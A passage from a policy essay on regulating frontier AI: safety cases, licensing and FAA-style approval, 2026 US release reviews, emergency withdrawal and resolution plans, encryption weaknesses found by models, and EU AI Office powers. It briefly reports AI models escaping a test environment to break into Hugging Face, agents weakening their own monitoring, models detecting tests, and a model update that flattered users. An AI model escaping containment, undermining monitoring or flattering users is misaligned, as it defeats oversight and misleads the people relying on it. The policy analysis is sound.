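A developer can meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results alone are not enough, because the developer must also explain why those tests are the right ones and why the results are good enough. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims branching out below it, and evidence at the end of each branch.

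Suppose a company sells access to a model on its own servers and has to address biological weapons. Its safety case might contain:

- a claim, that the model as sold does not make it much easier for a novice to produce a pathogen;
- an argument, that the model has some dangerous knowledge but the safeguards stop users from getting at it;
- evidence, such as how long outside experts needed to defeat the safeguards and how quickly the company's monitoring caught them;
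- assumptions, including that nobody steals the weights;
- events that cancel the case, such as the discovery of a reliable way around the safeguards, or a decision to connect the model to laboratory equipment.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments that a model is safe into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to test, but as models improve, developers can no longer claim it and must rely on arguments that are much harder to check.

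A safety case can also end up merely confirming what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator should therefore pay somebody to argue that the system under review is unsafe.

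### Proposals for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval. A development licence would apply earlier and might require a risk assessment before each training run and protection against theft. The paper says a deployment licence alone might be inadequate, because someone could steal a model before release, and because developers also use models internally, including some they may never release. Approval at the development stage is less common in other fields, but there are precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories must register with the government before they handle certain dangerous pathogens.

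Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only for activities where there was evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified. They also warned that acting before good standards existed could lock in bad rules. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which might gain from a licence that new competitors struggle to obtain. The paper suggests subsidies for smaller organisations.

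Regulators also have to decide how precise the requirements should be. A principle might state that a model must be safe and secure, while a rule might specify the exact test it has to pass. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as regulators learn. Their advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still immature, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

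The last assumption is harder to accept when a licence is at stake. A company fined under a vague principle can pay and keep operating, but a company refused a licence under one cannot sell its product and may not know what to fix. A regulator that starts with principles should at least have to explain each refusal in detail. It could then base its first rules on those decisions.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly if applied without adaptation. A pill is a fixed product, but an AI product might be the model alone or the model with its tools and instructions. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms. Risks may also spread between systems, and many companies share in building and using each one. Carpenter and Ezell want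 governments to learn from other forms of AI regulation and improve their tests before relying on approval.

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

*Certified Safe* takes most of its design from type certification, the process by which the FAA approves a new model of aircraft.

1. The manufacturer proposes a design and discusses it with the FAA.
2. The FAA draws up a "certification basis", the list of requirements that the design must meet. One requires a twin-engined airliner to have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them.
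3. The two sides agree on a plan that assigns tests or analyses to each requirement.
4. The manufacturer carries out the plan on the ground and in the air. The FAA checks the results and flies some of the tests with its own pilots.
5. The FAA issues a certificate for that design. It can ground the aircraft later if a fault appears.

The version for AI would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training, the developer would have to predict a range for the model's capabilities at several points during training. Suppose it predicts that the half-trained model will solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of hacking problems, and the model solves 70 percent. The developer would then have to revise its forecasts and might have to tighten security, and the regulator could pause the training. Developers would have good reason to predict accurately, because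 underestimating a model would risk a pause and overestimating it would mean paying for unnecessary safeguards.

During training, the developer and the regulator would write the certification basis and the test plan. After training, the developer would run the tests, and the regulator, with full access to the model, would repeat a sample of them without revealing in advance which ones. If the regulator approved the model, the developer would receive a document listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. Inspections, repeat tests and incident reports would continue for as long as the model was in service.

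The gates are well thought out, but the proposal doesn't list the safety requirements on which everything else depends. Aircraft engineers can measure a climb gradient of 1.2 percent, and they know from decades of accidents why it matters. AI has few requirements that are as measurable and well grounded in experience, so an early certification basis would have to rely on principles, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges.

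### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS relied on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

American law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the regulator while the manufacturer pays them. In 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

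During development, Boeing also roughly quadrupled the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surface at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. The change was easier to miss because Boeing had applied to amend the 737's existing certificate, which dated from 1967, and presented MCAS as an extension of an older system.

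The FAA had delegated checks to manufacturers for decades with tolerable results, and no regulator could employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The FAA's mistake was relying on Boeing to tell it what was new and how much that mattered. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since developers know far more about their models than anyone else and often present a new model as an update. The regulator could let developers run most of the tests, but it should decide for itself which changes need a new review.

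The safety record that supporters of approval cite should also be read with care. *Certified Safe* credits the FAA's process with limiting deaths in American commercial aviation to two from 2010 onwards. That count excludes the 346 people who died in aircraft the FAA had approved, because they were flying with foreign airlines. It also predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people but did not result from a certification failure.

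### What the United States did in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new AI models before release "just like an FDA drug". A draft executive order would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump pulled the draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

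*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order signed on 2 June, sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it "to other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer, because the trusted partners come first, although the period is often described as 30 days before public release. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

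Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action on Fable as a ban on foreigners using it. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. Both became available again on 1 July.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want this to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

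The administration finished the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that Protect Democracy sued a month later to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part.

### Is it licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together the steps did. He writes that the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when a company may release a model, and that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer can treat a request as optional. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) returned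 to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare, a legal site. He lists what remains unknown, including which models the framework covers.

Others reached the same view earlier, from different political positions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary preapproval regime. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee wrote that the GPT-5.6 episode settled the question of whether Anthropic had been singled out.

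They are right about the government's power, but the events only partly fit the definition of approval. Anthropic's models were already on sale, so their withdrawal was more like a recall. The GPT-5.6 episode was closer to approval because officials cleared the broad launch in advance. But no law barred OpenAI from launching without clearance, and outsiders don't know whether officials weighed evidence of safety or what evidence would have satisfied them. Both episodes also came before the framework was finished, so they are little evidence of how it works. The government has acquired a veto, but an approval system would also require it to examine the evidence and make a decision.

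A true licensing system would require an act of Congress. J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security that the order cites no statute that could support such a system, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, also in Just Security, thinks that the classified test is a solid foundation and that the review should be mandatory.

### Do the tests predict danger?

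An approval test can fail by passing a dangerous model or by rejecting a safe one. Suppose developers submit 30 models in a year, one of them is dangerous, and the test classifies both safe and dangerous models correctly 90 percent of the time. It will probably catch the dangerous model, but it will also reject about three of the 29 safe ones, so roughly three in four rejections would be mistakes.

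Wrongly refusing a safe model may be acceptable if the refusal only leads to further tests. Missed dangers are more worrying, particularly since models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. Patients in a drug trial also resemble those who will later take the drug, whereas nobody can draw a representative sample of everything that millions of users will ask a model to do, or of the tools they will connect to it.

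Testers can measure fairly well whether a model can break into a network, so it makes sense that the American order begins there. They are much less able to show that a model will behave well over months of unsupervised work. A regulator could reasonably require approval now for dangers that testers can measure well, and rely on monitoring and restrictions for the rest until there are reliable tests for them.

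### What a delay costs

Delaying a release costs the public only the extra value the new model would provide over the existing one. If that value is $50 million a day, a 30-day review costs $1.5 billion. To justify that cost, the review would have to cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points, which seems possible. For a $10 billion accident, the cut would have to be 15 percentage points, which seems very unlikely. These figures are invented, but they support Anderljung and colleagues' view that only the largest risks justify requiring a licence.

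A delay can also be useful in itself if defenders use it to fix the software flaws that the new model can find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* doubts that this will go smoothly, because finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and volunteer-run software projects and poorly funded utilities are slow to install fixes. A month's delay would therefore help a large bank more than a rural hospital.

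Reviews that overrun delay the benefits of new AI systems, and officials have a reason to let them overrun. The public blames a regulator for a disaster it allowed but seldom notices a benefit it held back. Critics have made this complaint about the FDA for half a century. A fixed deadline limits the problem, although an understaffed regulator may then reject applications it has not had time to read.

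A 30-day review also uses up part of a lead over foreign competitors that is only some months long, and it does nothing about a capable Chinese model that anyone can download. The American framework appears to leave out open models altogether, since Allen describes it as covering models whose developers do not release their code. Yet the case for review before release is strongest for open models, because no government can reverse their release. That case is also the hardest to make in American courts. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licence regardless.

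### Release may be too late

Unlike a drug, which does little harm before doctors prescribe it, an AI model can do harm as soon as its developer runs it. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and a licence for public release would not have prevented that. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that such a licence also would not stop theft before release or cover models kept for internal use. After this year's escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called for greater visibility into internal use and for powers to investigate serious incidents.

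Requiring a licence for every training run would close these gaps, but it would heavily burden developers and the regulator. Developers start many experiments, most of them harmless, and the regulator would have to judge each model before it exists. A more practical rule would require developers to notify the regulator of large training runs and prove their security in advance. They would then need approval before letting a model act on systems outside its test environment, and again before releasing it widely. Inspectors would still have to catch companies that skipped the first approval, and *Certified Safe* lists covert internal use among its hardest enforcement problems.

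### Secret discretion or a statute

The one real advantage of the administration's approach is speed. The administration acted within weeks on a new kind of hacking risk, while Congress had passed nothing. Even the Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Some secrecy is also justified, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train their models for it and show attackers what to aim at.

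But a developer cannot assemble evidence to meet a standard it is not allowed to read. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a decision was motivated by safety or a grudge. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal had more to do with that quarrel than with danger. This is unproven, but a government that gives no reasons cannot easily refute it. Conner also imagines officials secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

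The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears any approval system because a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It points to China, where a registration process for AI products grew into a licensing regime that also controls their output. A statute would not remove that danger, but it would give a company that is refused approval a law to cite in court, which it does not have now.

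Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing screening criteria, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether the government will review their model. Congress could also set a deadline for the review, require written reasons for every refusal and allow a quick appeal to a court that can see classified evidence.

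An approval system would also need a rule for what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If models were then approved automatically, as American drug law once allowed for new drugs, an overworked agency could let dangerous ones through, but if they stayed blocked until the agency decided, its delays could halt the industry. A sensible compromise would be to approve most covered models automatically at the deadline, but to require explicit approval for any that crossed a published danger threshold in testing.

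## Responding once harm has begun

Even a careful regulator will sometimes approve a model that turns out to be dangerous, and some models will cause harm before any regulator has looked at them. People can then respond in five ways. They can patch the model or the software that attackers are using it against. They can restrict the model to fewer users or fewer powers, for example by letting it read a bank's records but not make payments. They can withdraw it from use entirely. Operators may also have to shut down systems connected to the model, and someone eventually has to restore the services that stopped.

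| Response | Who can order it | How fast | Can it be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patching | The developer, or the owner of the software under attack | Hours for a filter on a model's answers, months for old hospital equipment | Usually, by going back to the earlier version |
| Restricting access | The developer or its cloud company; in the EU, the Commission | Minutes for a company, days or weeks for a government | Yes |
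| Withdrawing the model | The developer; in the EU, the Commission | Minutes to a day for a company, longer for a government | Yes |
| Shutting down connected systems | Their operator, or a sector regulator such as the FAA | Minutes to hours | Yes, but a restart can take days |
| Restoring services | Their operator | Hours to months | Yes, but a second stoppage may do more damage |

Developers can act fastest. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. It began reversing the update three days after release and finished about a day later. But a developer has to notice the problem first. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The off switch also has to be somewhere the model can't reach, since OpenAI's agents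 have already weakened their own monitoring.

Governments have much weaker powers over AI models than over aircraft. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses, but the Act sets no emergency timetable for doing so. California's SB 53 gives no official the power to withdraw a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 depended on US export controls, which Congress did not design for emergencies.

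CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set a precedent in January 2024 when it gave federal civilian agencies about 48 hours to disconnect Ivanti remote-access products that hackers were exploiting. CISA could not give the same order to a private hospital, but Congress could extend the power to critical services that depend on a compromised AI model.

Restoring services may be harder than stopping them. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that electricity grids increasingly rely on AI, while AI relies on electricity, water and telecommunications. Engineers restart a dead grid from a few power stations that can start without outside electricity. If the restart required a model whose data centre had no power, the grid would stay down. Grid operators therefore need a restart procedure that works without AI, and staff who have practised it.

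### What a resolution plan does for a bank

Resolution is the process by which an authority takes over a failing bank and keeps its essential services running while it sells or closes the rest. Lehman Brothers had no plan for this when it collapsed in September 2008. The administrators of its London business found that head office had swept the business's cash to New York, so they had to look for money to pay the staff they needed.

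Large banks now have resolution plans, often called living wills. American banks write their own and regulators review them, while in Britain and the EU the authorities write them. A plan identifies the bank's critical functions, such as payments, and the staff, computer systems and money needed to keep them going. It also lists the parts the authority would sell or close. The law also gives the authorities some time by making trading partners wait a day or two before they cancel certain contracts with a bank in resolution.

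Officials still have to be willing to use the plan. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, but they arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead, partly because they feared that using the plan would set off a wider crisis. An AI regulator whose only plan was to withdraw a system completely would probably hesitate too, so the plan also needs milder steps.

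Mehta proposes groups of defenders, each responsible for one kind of threat, with playbooks of steps agreed in advance, such as isolating a model from a network or revoking access to it. The most severe cases would go to the National Security Council. Developers' staff could rotate through the groups but would stand aside when their own company was involved. The arrangement would help in the first hours, when a trick that works against one company's model may also work against its rivals' models.

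For the days that follow, a plan for a widely used model should cover at least these points:

- **Dependent services.** The developer lists the customers whose failure would endanger lives or stop payments. Software vendors have to report their own customers, because a hospital may use a model without the developer knowing.
- **Substitutes.** Each service names an older model, a rival model or a team of people, and shows how much work the substitute can take on. An older version from the same developer may have the same flaw.
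- **Order of shutdown.** The plan says which users and functions go first, and how agents finish or record the task they are in the middle of.
- **Who decides.** A named official and a deputy can order each step at any hour. The developer can always stop its own model without waiting for them.
- **Money and custody.** The developer pays in advance for enough computing power to serve critical customers for, say, 90 days. If it goes bankrupt, nobody may sell the weights to a buyer whom the government has not approved.

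Banking has no close equivalent of the rule on selling model weights. A bankruptcy court could create a new emergency by selling a frontier model to the highest bidder, whereas a failed bank's loans are not dangerous, whoever buys them.

### When withdrawal would halt hospitals or payments

Suppose attackers can hijack a model that hospitals and payment companies use. Leaving it running does £20 million of damage an hour, of which £1 million comes through those critical users. Cutting them off without warning would cost £100 million, but giving them six hours to switch to substitutes would reduce that cost to £10 million. Other users would lose little from being cut off, with or without warning.

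Immediate withdrawal for everyone costs £100 million. Six hours' notice for everyone costs 6 × £20 million + £10 million = £130 million. If the developer cuts off ordinary users at once and gives only the critical ones six hours, the cost is

6 × £1 million + £10 million = £16 million.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the order of shutdown matters so much. A staged shutdown would stop being worthwhile if the damage through critical users rose to £15 million an hour, because it would then cost £100 million, the same as immediate withdrawal. And if the model might do something irreversible in those six hours, such as publish every patient's records, the developer should at least remove its ability to do anything except answer questions.

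None of these responses work without substitutes for the AI system. If a regulator discovers during the emergency that hospitals have no other way to process referrals, shutting the system down and leaving it running are both terrible options.

### A model that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model stayed in circulation. If 100,000 people had downloaded a dangerous open-weight model and a government persuaded 99 percent of them to delete it, 1,000 people would still have copies they could share with anyone who wanted one. The people who kept the model would also be the most likely to misuse it.

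A government can still ask hosting sites to delist the model and cloud companies to stop running it. This may be worth doing because it makes misuse slower and less convenient. But most of the effort has to go into protecting whatever the model can damage, for example by fixing the software flaws it can exploit. SB 1047's shutdown requirement reflected this limit, covering only models and copies under the developer's control.

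Open weights are also useful in an outage because no developer can withdraw a model that a hospital runs on its own machines. A modest open model may therefore be one of the best substitutes for a frontier model that has become unavailable.

### Rehearsing the decisions

Governments have published little about how well they would handle an AI emergency. In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises with companies, in which participants talked through an imagined AI security incident. It used the lessons in a January 2025 playbook on what information companies and agencies should voluntarily share.

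In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives took part in an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, in which they weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). Legislators would not run the response to a real attack, but an exercise like this could teach them which powers officials lack. Japan's finance minister said in October that the G7 countries also intend to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance. Officials had not set a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026).

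*OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) describes war games in which leading AI companies prepare for a political backlash against their products. The public would benefit more if these companies and the government practised stopping such a disaster. An exercise could begin with a phone call at three on a Sunday morning and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to withdraw a model. The organisers should publish the result.

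### Giving defenders a head start

Sometimes a developer discovers a danger before anyone has exploited it, and can choose who learns of it first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software.

On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so the selected organisations had a head start of roughly two months. OpenAI announced a similar staged release in September. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

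A head start, like a delayed release, is least helpful to organisations that are slow to install fixes. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which more than 100 companies said that organisations had only months to prepare, with hospitals and water plants among the likely targets. A private company is also making a public decision when it chooses who gets early access. A government could draw up a better list of recipients if it knew which suppliers the most critical services share.

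### The encryption weaknesses

A harder case followed in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Encryption protects data by making anyone without the key solve a mathematical problem that should take impossibly long. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

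The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request was weeks old by then. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, describes how the NSA pushed back against the reports on 8 December.

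The warnings to the public were confusing. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in the move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, but the same day it joined other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger and that cryptocurrencies plunged.

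In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both companies also now planned to move their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later.

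*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) openly described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, because neither attack affected systems in use. It seems sensible to publish results that threaten no deployed system, so that outside experts can check them, and to delay publishing the rest, so that the owners of threatened systems have time to respond before attackers learn the method.

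*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts caution about disclosing weaknesses in encryption but opposes slowing the research that finds them. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so if legitimate researchers slow down, adversaries may find the same weakness first.

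A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca compares three periods: x, the years data must stay secret; y, the years its owner needs to switch to new encryption; and z, the years until somebody can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data is already in danger, because an eavesdropper can record it now and read it later. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs three years to switch is safe only if the old encryption lasts another 23 years.

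A pause in the research is meant to delay attackers. If Goldwasser is right, it delays them very little, while continued research persuades owners to protect their systems sooner. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her view. But intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, in which case the research would help attackers act sooner. Keeping the research in a small, well-guarded team, as the NSA reportedly asked, looks like a better way to deal with the risk of theft than stopping the research.

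### The case for resilience

Restricting releases and keeping findings secret only delay harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defences centred on resilience, now the most neglected of them. Resilience is a system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*.

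One argument for strengthening defenses is that access to dangerous AI is hard to control. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and possible to track, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A policy that relies on keeping dangerous models out of circulation could fail after a single breakthrough that made training cheaper. It would also need ever stricter controls on what people may publish and build. Well-defended computers make a hospital safer regardless of who attacks it or which model they use.

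History gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws and improved their testing and patching, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have gained a lot from them because they know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. Their proposals include AI-assisted security testing for those organisations and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

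The case for resilience is strong, and the open-weight problem makes it stronger. Even a regulator who expects prevention to work most of the time should prepare for it to fail. The main practical weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, is that resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to spend money and work together, which American government in particular has done badly.

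### Harms that nobody can absorb

Some harms are too large to recover from, however well people prepare. If better defences prevented 90 percent of the damage from any attack, a cyberattack that would have cost $10 billion would cost $1 billion, which a large economy can absorb. But a pandemic that would have killed 50 million people would still kill 5 million.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that misuse of advanced AI could kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks a strict attempt to stop such models from spreading would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She prefers resilience. The argument therefore depends on how long restrictions can delay that spread and whether anyone uses that time, as well as on the size of the harm.

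In biology, those who want to restrict AI models and those who want to make society more resilient are closer than they seem. Screening DNA orders prevents attacks rather than helping society absorb them. It moves the barrier from the model to the laboratory supplier, where it also stops attackers who never used AI. A government could support screening and still restrict the few models that give the most help with pathogens, since delaying access to them by even six months would let more suppliers begin screening.

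The disagreement is deeper about AI that escapes human control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that any estimate of its limits would prove wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan first set out their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejects such rapid improvement and expects people to stay in control. If they are right, societies will have years to strengthen hospitals, grids and banks. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could find new weaknesses in those defences faster than people can repair them, and people would have to stop it before anyone ran it.

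## The oversight body: powers, staff and independence

To stop a dangerous model before anyone runs it, someone in government needs the legal power to act and enough technical skill to know when to use that power. At the end of 2026, the power and the skill mostly belong to different bodies. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can start proceedings that can lead to fines of billions of euros, but it has only about three dozen people to evaluate models. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff but cannot order a developer to do anything.

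### Four kinds of oversight body

A government can create a single agency for AI, add an AI unit to an existing regulator, form a council of the regulators it already has, or fund a technical institute with no power to enforce anything.

A single agency would keep scarce experts together. Few people outside the frontier developers can evaluate their models, and if six regulators each hired their own, none might end up with a complete team. Each could also assume that another was dealing with a problem. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), earlier drafts of that California bill would have created such an agency, the Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, by July 2027, but legislators gave the work to an existing agency instead.

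A single agency would struggle if a model kept running but led 40 banks to approve bad loans. Its staff could find the fault in the model. But they would not know how to value the loans and could not order a bank to set money aside for the losses, so the banking supervisor would still have to handle most of the response.

An AI unit inside an existing regulator can start sooner, because it inherits inspectors, lawyers and procedures that have survived court challenges. New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. But such a unit is poorly equipped for dangers unlike those its parent handles. If a developer told New York that one of its internal models could help to design a pathogen, the AI office would probably have to look outside the department for experts on biology. The department's superintendent would also probably deal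 with a failing insurer before a vague warning about AI.

Each member of a council sees only one sector, but together they have the best chance of noticing that banks, hospitals and power companies all depend on one model. But councils decide slowly. The EU's AI Board, a council of representatives from the member states, met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, Uuk reports. If an AI agent got loose in hospital networks on a Saturday night, a council would have nobody on duty who could order a shutdown, unless it had given one member that authority in advance.

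A technical institute without enforcement powers gets cooperation that an enforcer might not. Developers have less to fear from showing it their unreleased models, and scientists may prefer research to writing penalty notices. But the arrangement fails when a developer refuses access, and developers have more reason to refuse when they have something to hide.

A country can combine these forms. Mehta suggests, as an illustration, that in the United States the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could receive reports of dangerous models, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, did the technical work. But the bureau also runs export controls and can stop a developer from selling a model abroad, so developers would probably report less.

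It seems better to give an institute a legal right to test models and leave orders and fines to a separate enforcer, which would see the institute's conclusions. Developers would be less candid with the institute than they are with testers who have no power over them, but that candour is of little use if it ends at the first bad result.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it is a unit inside an existing regulator, although the Commission also proposes laws and negotiates trade deals. For the first year after its rules for general-purpose models took effect, it could only talk to developers about them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained formal powers over any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes. Christoph (2026), in *How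 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out how the powers escalate:

1. **Documents.** Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
2. **Model access.** If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including the source code.
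3. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer simply for ignoring a request for documents, so fines need not be a last resort. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion, and Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. The Commission also imposes these fines itself, which is an advantage over the EU's data-protection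 law, whose enforcement depends on authorities in 27 countries, some of them short of staff.

A case can also end in a settlement. The developer may offer commitments, such as keeping its test agents off the open internet, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. This could change the developer's behaviour within weeks, without the Commission having to prove a breach. But the two sides bargain in private, and an office with few staff will be tempted to accept a weak offer.

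According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers only when those are not enough.

### The first four months

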